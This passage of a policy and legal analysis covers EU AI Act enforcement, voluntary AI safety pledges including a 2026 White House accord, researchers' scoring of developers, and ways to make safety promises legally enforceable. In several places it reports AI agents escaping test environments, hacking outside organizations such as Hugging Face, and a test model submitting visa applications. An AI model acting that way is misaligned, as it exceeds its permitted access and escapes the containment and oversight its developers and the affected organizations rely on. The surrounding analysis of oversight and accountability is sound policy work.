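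Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it must still comply with the Act.

### The first investigations

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, none of which would go to victims.

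Uuk says the Commission began asking developers how they were complying about three weeks later, and he cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all received requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily after their agents hacked outside organizations, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Commission's questions concern security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

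On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It also wants to know whether the agents affected any organization based in the EU.

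The companies may have a strong defense, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could answer that the duty to assess systemic risk also covers a company's internal research, which Bloomberg's sources think is possible. That argument would be easier to make if the escaped agents ran on models already on the market. If the exemption protects these tests, Europe would have little power under the Act to punish such escapes.

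### The poisoned resident in Europe

Suppose the attack on the water utility happens in Germany in 2028 and involves an assistant and a model that both went on sale in 2027. The resident's easiest claim might be against the utility over the water itself, without involving AI. The directive's preamble lists water as a product, and water with too much chlorine is plainly less safe than the public expects. The utility would owe compensation even if it had been careful, and the intruder's crime would not reduce the amount. The utility would then have a reason to seek repayment from the software company and the developer.

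The resident might still sue the developer, for example because the utility could not pay. The resident could use the utility's logs, which show that the assistant sent the commands, to make the claim plausible. The resident could then ask the court to order the developer to produce its report on the model and its incident report to the AI Office. The AI Office keeps its copies confidential, but that would not prevent the order, which would cover the developer's own copies. The code of practice is public and describes what a model report must contain, so the resident can name the document without having seen it, which makes the request easier to justify.

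A report showing that the model could attack industrial controllers and that its safeguards had failed in testing would be strong evidence of a defect. If the developer refused to produce the report, the court would presume a defect. A favorable report would help the developer less than in an American negligence case, because under European law a developer is liable for a defective product even if it tested the product carefully.

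The resident would find it much harder to obtain the AI Office's own documents, such as its evaluation of the model. The directive's right to disclosure applies to the defendant, and national law governs evidence that other parties hold. Under the EU's rules on public access to documents, the Commission can also generally refuse to release documents if disclosure would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests.

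If the Commission fined the developer for failing to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, the resident would argue that the developer had broken a mandatory product safety rule, so the court should presume a defect. No court has decided whether the AI Act's duties on systemic risk count as such rules. Those duties fit an attack on a water supply better than the suicide of a single chatbot user. The fine alone would not create a presumption, and a fine for filing a report late would be little evidence that the model was defective. Breaking the code would not create a presumption either, because the code is voluntary.

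The resident has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. A Commission decision might arrive in time to help, but a resident who already suspects the model can't safely wait for one.

The utility could not use the directive to recover the cost of its pumps, and the bakery could not use it to recover lost sales. Both would have to rely on German negligence or contract law, without the directive's presumptions or its right to evidence.

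## What have developers promised voluntarily, and have they kept their word?

Frontier developers have published many of the documents they promised, though often late or with important parts missing. They have a worse record on promises that would slow them down, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened commitments, arguing that competitors might not make the same sacrifice. The newest joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, relies on auditors and company boards instead of publication. Its first deadlines fall on December 31, so as of early December it was too soon to judge whether the companies had kept it.

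### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included promises to have insiders and outside experts try to elicit harmful behavior from their models, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on their new models' capabilities and limitations. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that the commitments were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those already available. A company could therefore keep its word without publishing anything more about a model it was already selling.

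Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, as Saenz reported in *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*. Apple became the sixteenth in 2024.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which competing developers discuss safety methods and share information about threats. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum is not a regulator, and its members fund it. A year after the first pledge, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* that without federal legislation, the best the country could do was demand that companies follow through.

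The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each company also had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and set thresholds in it beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

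However, each company chose its own thresholds, and their choices differed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. xAI and the coding company Magic rely on benchmark scores far more than most others. Two companies can therefore both keep the Seoul promise while holding their models to very different standards. The policies also typically include plans for revision, so a company that changes its policy has not necessarily broken its word.

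### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

"Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed the accord on September 29, 2026, with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier pledges, did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. By the time of the signing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

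Each company agreed to set up what the accord calls four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

1. **Controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
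2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

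If OpenAI had followed the accord before its agent broke into Hugging Face, the first layer should have contained the agent or caught it quickly. The second and third might have revealed beforehand that the testing environment was weak, and the fourth would have made it harder for executives to ignore a warning. Because the first layer applies during training, the accord covers models that the public has never used, which is an improvement on a promise to publish a report at release.

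All four layers send information to people inside the company or working for it. According to the accord, quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But none of the layers requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or the board committee's conclusions. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to publish a summary of their audits once that part of its law takes effect in 2028.

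| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| What they promised to publish | Reports on new models' capabilities and limits | A safety framework and information on how they carry it out | Nothing specific |
| Outside checks | Experts try to make models misbehave | Outside evaluators, as appropriate | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
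| Promise to stop if a model is too dangerous | No | Yes, by the company's own thresholds | No |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It creates no regulatory requirements, but that doesn't settle whether a court could enforce any of it. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start," and Zuckerberg made the same point at the White House, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

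Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can decide how far their own oversight extends. He has a strong point, particularly about the audits. One company could give its auditor months of access to staff and internal models, while another could hand over a folder of policies for a week, and both could claim to have kept the third promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels", which audit reports could state so that readers would know how much an audit can and cannot establish. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that auditors examine the whole organization, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions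 about safety.

### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some on December 3, after the companies met with Trump's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX now owns xAI.

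These are deadlines for setting up oversight. A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. They may also start work a month before the company has minimum standards for them to check. The promise about the board is weaker still, because the White House wrote only that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

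The task force could add some pressure. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification," and one of them, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting hacks, jailbreaks and other problems to the government. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its October meeting, so it was unclear what it would do to a company that reported late.

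### Federal tests under unpublished rules

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 had created a separate voluntary arrangement. Developers can give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models during a 30-day window. The agencies cannot approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The accord is at least public, so anyone can compare a company's conduct with it, but the administration did not publish the framework for the June arrangement. The September letter from ARI and other advocates objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models, and asked officials to develop the framework openly and publish it.

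There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tests in advance could train its model to pass them. Foreign hackers could learn from the results which attacks a model makes easier and which weaknesses most worry American agencies. Developers might also hold back information if they expected competitors to read it. Because participation is voluntary, a company that disliked the publicity could leave.

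These arguments justify hiding test questions and sensitive results, but not the rules. The government could publish which models qualify, how long the review lasts, who can see the results, whether agencies may use a model for their own operations, and what happens when officials find a serious danger. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat all developers alike or whether a developer can ignore a bad result without consequences.

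Publication could also help someone like the poisoned resident in the water case, who has to justify a request for documents without having seen them. If the rules showed that agencies normally test models like the developer's for attacks on industrial controllers, the resident could ask for the results of those tests, though the developer might still resist on national security grounds.

### How researchers score the companies

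Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave points only for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged roughly 54%.

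A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. The company might have had poor security, or excellent security that it didn't disclose. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defenses would help a thief. But a company could still publish the general standard it meets and have an outsider confirm it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

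Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tested the Seoul pledge differently. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they compared twelve companies' frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice for each criterion from among the twelve frameworks would score 52%.

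The criteria demand much more than the Seoul text did, so a score of 20% does not mean that a company kept a fifth of its promise. Still, some of the most common gaps concern central parts of the pledge. The frameworks generally failed to state in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate, or which capabilities would make it pause development, and a company that hasn't defined an intolerable risk can't easily break its promise to stop when it reaches one.

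The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than safety. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do, what risks it poses, and how people use it after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

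Scores rose in 2024 partly because the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and some included information they had never published. The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators and added xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Adding companies can lower the average by itself. If ten companies each score 58 one year and three new companies enter the next year with 14 points each, the average falls to about 48, even if none of the original ten has become more secretive. The index is therefore better evidence of what companies withheld in 2025 than of how much they changed in a year.

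High scores are even weaker evidence that a model is safe. IBM earned its 95 partly by disclosing information such as the sources of its data, which may matter to writers and musicians but doesn't make a cyberattack less likely. OpenAI came first in the study of the 2023 commitments, and about a year later its agent broke into Hugging Face. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The researchers who scored OpenAI relied on public documents, so they could not have seen those warnings.

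### Late reports and withdrawn promises

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on March 25, 2025 and published a model card, its version of a transparency report, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google said it was honoring. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a release. Hundreds of thousands of people can use an "experimental" model, and its dangers are as real as those of a full release.

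OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, explaining that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. This was a plausible reading of a pledge limited to the most capable models, but OpenAI itself decided which models counted. xAI's delays are harder to excuse. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. It also published Grok 4's model card that month, six weeks after releasing the model. California's SB 53 now makes the timing of these reports a legal requirement.

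Other promises would have required more than publishing a document. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The team responsible broke up in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Outsiders could not check how much computing power safety research received, because the company had never promised to publish the figure.

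In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy unilaterally committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities had proved less clear than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could not achieve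 some of the strongest protections alone. It now distinguishes what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The case for the change has some merit. A company that announces a change openly treats the public better than one that leaves a promise on its website that it plans to ignore. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones might end up with the most capable models. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise, and the promise was valuable because it applied when stopping would hurt the company. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which made no exception for what other companies were doing. Anthropic could argue that it still sets its own thresholds under that pledge, which again shows how little the pledge specifies. Several companies might together accept a limit that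 none would accept alone.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure, including regular risk reports on its models and, in some circumstances, outside review of them.

### What an outside reviewer found

In November 2026 METR checked one of those reports, a risk report Anthropic had published in August, against internal evidence. The report discussed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and METR concluded that it had understated the acceleration. Such acceleration matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may develop dangerous capabilities faster than it can prepare for them.

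METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal company data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. At double the earlier pace, a company that had expected a year to prepare for a certain level of ability would have six months.

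Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's finding does not prove that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead readers. Estimates like these involve judgment, and the August report could have been too cautious about a trend that became clearer in the autumn.

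A researcher scoring public documents would have given Anthropic credit for the August report, because the company published the report it had promised. Only someone with access to internal data could find that the report's figure was too low. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing that access, which few developers have matched. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publication could help other developers go faster. Anyone outside the two organizations therefore has to take METR's word for the central estimate.

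## How can a public promise become legally enforceable?

A broken safety promise can have legal consequences if it misled customers or investors, if it was part of a contract, or if it helps an injured person prove carelessness. Most developers' pledges are too vague, or too easy to withdraw, for such claims to succeed. A developer that wanted to be bound by its pledge could write one that a court would enforce.

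Suppose a developer writes on its website, "We will publish an outside evaluation of every new frontier model before we release it." It then releases its next model without one. Nobody has been hurt yet. The table assumes that the promise is not in a safety framework covered by California's SB 53. If it were, the state could seek a penalty.

| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Remedy | Main weakness |
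|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them | An order controlling future conduct | A first breach may cost little |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general, and often customers who lost money | Much the same, with differences between states | Penalties for each violation, court orders, refunds | The company may call the promise protected speech |
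| Securities law | Investors, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The company misled investors about something important, often knowingly | Damages, penalties | A later change of mind is not fraud |
| Contract | The other party, or an outsider whom the contract entitles to sue | A binding promise, a breach and usually a loss | Damages or an agreed payment | A statement on a website is rarely a contract |
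| Government purchasing | The agency, the Justice Department, a whistleblower | Breach of a condition or, for fraud, a knowing falsehood that mattered to payment | Cancellation, triple damages | The agency may overlook the breach |
| Negligence | An injured person | Carelessness that caused the injury | Compensation | Nobody can sue until someone is hurt |

### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes deception as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC does not have to prove that the developer intended to deceive anyone. Its best evidence might be that the promise stayed on the developer's website after the release, while new customers were signing up. The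 FTC normally presumes that an explicit claim matters to buyers. The developer could respond that someone looking for recipes doesn't choose a chatbot based on its evaluations, though a hospital might.

Even the voluntary White House pledges of 2023 may fall under section 5 of the FTC Act. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that breaking them could expose a company to FTC action. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could enforce them.

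In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises. Facebook paid no fine but accepted a 20-year order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its quickest way to get customers their money back. A developer that broke a public promise would probably receive an order to keep its promises in its first case, and risk serious penalties only if it broke that order.

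On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The FTC asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what they did. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of a sales presentation assuring a business that AI agents run in contained environments. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for such a claim before making it.

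Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so enforcement depends on the agency's priorities. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other, unnamed AI companies had also received demands. Anthropic had just warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). If a developer on better terms with the administration broke the same promise, the FTC might not act.

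State attorneys general can sue companies over false public statements, and they can often seek penalties for a first violation. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. In August a judge added $567 million. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states that sued OpenAI in October are taking the same approach. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. No court has yet issued such an order.

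The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses OpenAI's public statements as evidence of deception, including its claim that safety is "core to our mission" and its reassurances to parents. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If our developer signed up 5,000 Floridians while the false promise was on its website, and a court counted each signup as a violation, the developer could owe up to $50 million.

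A developer may argue that its safety policy contributes to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument when a Californian sued over its statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that those statements were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were false or misleading. The ruling is a stronger precedent against developers whose safety promises resemble sales pitches.

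### Misleading investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. The risk warnings in its filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). They include a warning of "existential risk to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

These warnings mostly protect the company, since an investor who read that something might go wrong can't easily complain when it does. But a warning can mislead people if it describes as a possibility something that has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, without mentioning the flaw. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue on that basis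 in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If our developer had already skipped publishing an outside evaluation when it warned investors that it "may not always" publish them, investors could make the same argument.

People who buy shares in a public offering can generally recover from the company if its registration statement contained an important falsehood when it took effect. Unlike other investors, they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But they can't recover just because the company broke a promise. They would have to show that the statement was untrue when it took effect, for instance because executives had already decided to skip the next evaluation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company but won't slow development on its own. If Anthropic honestly planned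 to accept the evaluators and later changed its mind, investors would have a weak claim.

A statement about the past is easier to test than a promise about the future. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sells technology to restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its AI eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders, when most orders still needed human help. An AI developer makes the same sort of claim if it says, "Every model we have released has had an outside evaluation."

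Securities law compensates investors, not the people a model endangers. Even investors may recover nothing if the share price doesn't fall when the market learns of the missing evaluation. The price could even rise, because the developer released its model sooner.

Anthropic's legal form does little to make its public promises enforceable. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as responsible AI development "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balancing duty, and courts give directors wide discretion.

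### Contracts and bonds

A business customer could write the evaluation promise into its contract, but would have to show what the breach cost. After JetBlue gave passengers' data to a government contractor, contrary to its privacy policy, passengers sued for breach of contract. A federal court dismissed the case in 2005, partly because they had not lost any money. A customer would have the same problem if the developer skipped the evaluation but the model worked well.

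The parties to a transparency agreement can set the damages for a breach in advance. American courts enforce such clauses if the amount is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if its purpose is to punish. Suppose several developers sign a contract to publish evaluations before releasing a model, and the wait costs each about $100 million in delayed sales. A developer that skips the wait gains business at the others' expense, so a payment of about $100 million to them is defensible as compensation. A court would probably not enforce a payment of $5 billion chosen to frighten everyone into compliance.

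Developers might also agree to forgive one another's breaches. The contract could prevent this by giving an outsider the right to enforce it and requiring that outsider's consent to any change. The European Commission's standard contract for sending personal data abroad lets the people whose data it covers enforce many of its terms, even though they never signed it.

The Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety is a closer model for a transparency agreement. Clothing brands signed it with two global trade unions in 2013, after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The accord provided for independent inspectors, published their reports and let the unions take brands to binding arbitration. One brand settled such a case for $2.3 million in 2018. Unlike rival brands, the unions had a reason to bring it.

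A bond makes collection easier. The developer deposits money with a trustee, who returns it once the evaluation is published and otherwise pays it to whomever the contract names. The deposit has to exceed what the developer would gain by breaking its promise. If releasing a model six weeks early is worth $300 million, the developer would still profit after forfeiting a $50 million bond. Anyone can see that an evaluation is missing, so a bond somewhat above $300 million might be enough. If outsiders would discover a breach only one time in four, the bond would need to be above $1.2 billion.

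Calling the payment a bond doesn't exempt it from the rule against penalties, because courts look at what the clause does. A legislature could remove doubt about whether the bond is enforceable by requiring it by law. Since 1977, for example, federal law has required coal companies to post a bond before they dig a surface mine, and they get it back after they restore the land.

### Conditions on government purchases

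A federal agency could refuse to buy any model whose developer doesn't publish an outside evaluation, and cancel the contract after a breach. If the developer also knowingly and falsely certified that it had complied, the False Claims Act would let the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. For a $20 million purchase, that could mean $60 million if a court found the model worthless without the evaluation, but a court would more likely count only part of the price as the loss.

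Whistleblowers can bring these cases on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a defense contractor, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. The former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million.

The falsehood must have mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays in full while knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter. In our example, the agency can see that no evaluation has appeared, so if it likes the model and keeps paying, it would undermine a later fraud case.

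The federal government already uses its purchases to influence how developers build models. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to require ideological neutrality in their contracts for language models, and to make the developer pay the cost of shutting a model down if the agency cancels the contract over a breach. Agencies could use the same kind of clause to cover evaluations, although a developer could still decline to sell to the government.

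### After someone is hurt

Once the model has injured someone, that person can cite the promise in a negligence case. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in this way. The poisoned resident in the water case could argue that the developer itself had considered outside evaluation a sensible precaution. Courts generally admit a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care but don't treat them as the legal standard, partly because doing so would encourage companies to write weaker rules.

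The promise may also create a duty. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and mariners relied on the light, it had to take care to keep it working. Although the resident never read the developer's website, the software company's reliance could support the resident's claim if the company skipped its own tests because it expected an outside evaluation. The resident would still have to prove that the missing evaluation would have prevented the poisoning.

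### Wording that a court can use

Suppose the developer had written, "We are committed to working towards appropriate outside evaluation of our most capable models." It could release ten models without an evaluation and say that it was still working towards one. Real pledges contain similar language. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* (2026) describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" its promises. This fairly describes unfinished work, but it doesn't establish when Anthropic would be in breach. Courts often dismiss such statements as too general for anyone to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit for this reason, brought by shareholders of the health insurer Cigna over the company's praise of its own integrity and compliance.

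A precise promise is not much better than a vague one if the company can withdraw it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI labs revise their commitments unilaterally and don't have to justify their safety decisions before any forum. Privacy law limits such revisions a little. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning of changing its privacy policy and then renting out information collected under the old one. By analogy, a developer that dropped a promise might owe something to customers who had paid for a year in advance, but it could probably still drop the promise for everyone who signed up later.

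A version of the sample promise that someone could enforce might read:

> Until December 31, 2029, we will not let anyone except evaluators and government testers use a covered model before an outside evaluation of it has been on our website for seven days. A covered model is any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later versions that we train further, whatever we call the release. The evaluator must own no part of our company, must test the version we release, and must control the wording of its report. The report may leave out only details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. We can weaken this promise only after 12 months' public notice. If we break it, our trustee will pay our $400 million deposit to the fund named below.

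The computing threshold prevents the developer from deciding afterward that a model was not a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The phrase "whatever we call the release" covers an "experimental" launch like Google's. A claimant would need only the release date, the publication date and the amount of computing. Developers often keep the amount of computing secret, so the developer should publish that too. The promise would work best inside a contract, because a court might otherwise treat the deposit clause as an ordinary statement on a website.

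Under wording this precise, a developer that retrained a model to fix a dangerous flaw would have to wait for a new evaluation before giving users the safer version. The promise would need an exception for urgent repairs, with a deadline for evaluating them afterward. The text also doesn't require the evaluation to be favorable, so the developer could publish a damning report, wait seven days and release the model.

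### What the outside evaluator needs

The promise also achieves little if the evaluation is superficial. After the 2012 settlement, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy program every two years. The assessor, PwC, reported that the privacy controls were working effectively in the period ending in February 2017. Facebook had known since December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

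An evaluator of a frontier model needs the version that the developer plans to release, enough time, and permission to test it both with and without its safeguards. To check claims about how the developer manages risk, it also needs staff interviews, internal test results and incident logs. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review of its hacking incidents in which METR would see every transcript. With that access, METR could check whether Anthropic had chosen a fair sample, which it could not do if it saw only the selected transcripts.

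Independence is harder to arrange, because the developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, told consumers that it rechecked every site each year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of those checks, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. A regulator can therefore pursue the evaluator, but it is better to remove the evaluator's financial incentive to be lenient. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the firms. AI developers could pay into a common fund and let a third party assign the evaluators.

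The two sides should agree on the tests and the standard for passing them before anyone sees results, or the developer can argue afterward that a failed test was irrelevant. The evaluator must also be free to publish. A workable contract might give the developer two weeks to request redactions, let the evaluator decide whether to make them, and require the report to say what kind of information is missing. At least one developer has started to write down such terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate provisions for selecting external reviewers, for their timing and access, and for publication and redactions. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment show why the terms on publication and redactions matter.

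Brinsa reports that the FTC also plans to ask METR for information. Such requests could make evaluations more useful for enforcement, but they could also make developers more reluctant to let evaluators see anything embarrassing.

### Breaches that only insiders can see

Anyone can see online that a developer has not published an evaluation, but only its employees can tell whether it gave the evaluator a safer version of the model or concealed a failed test.

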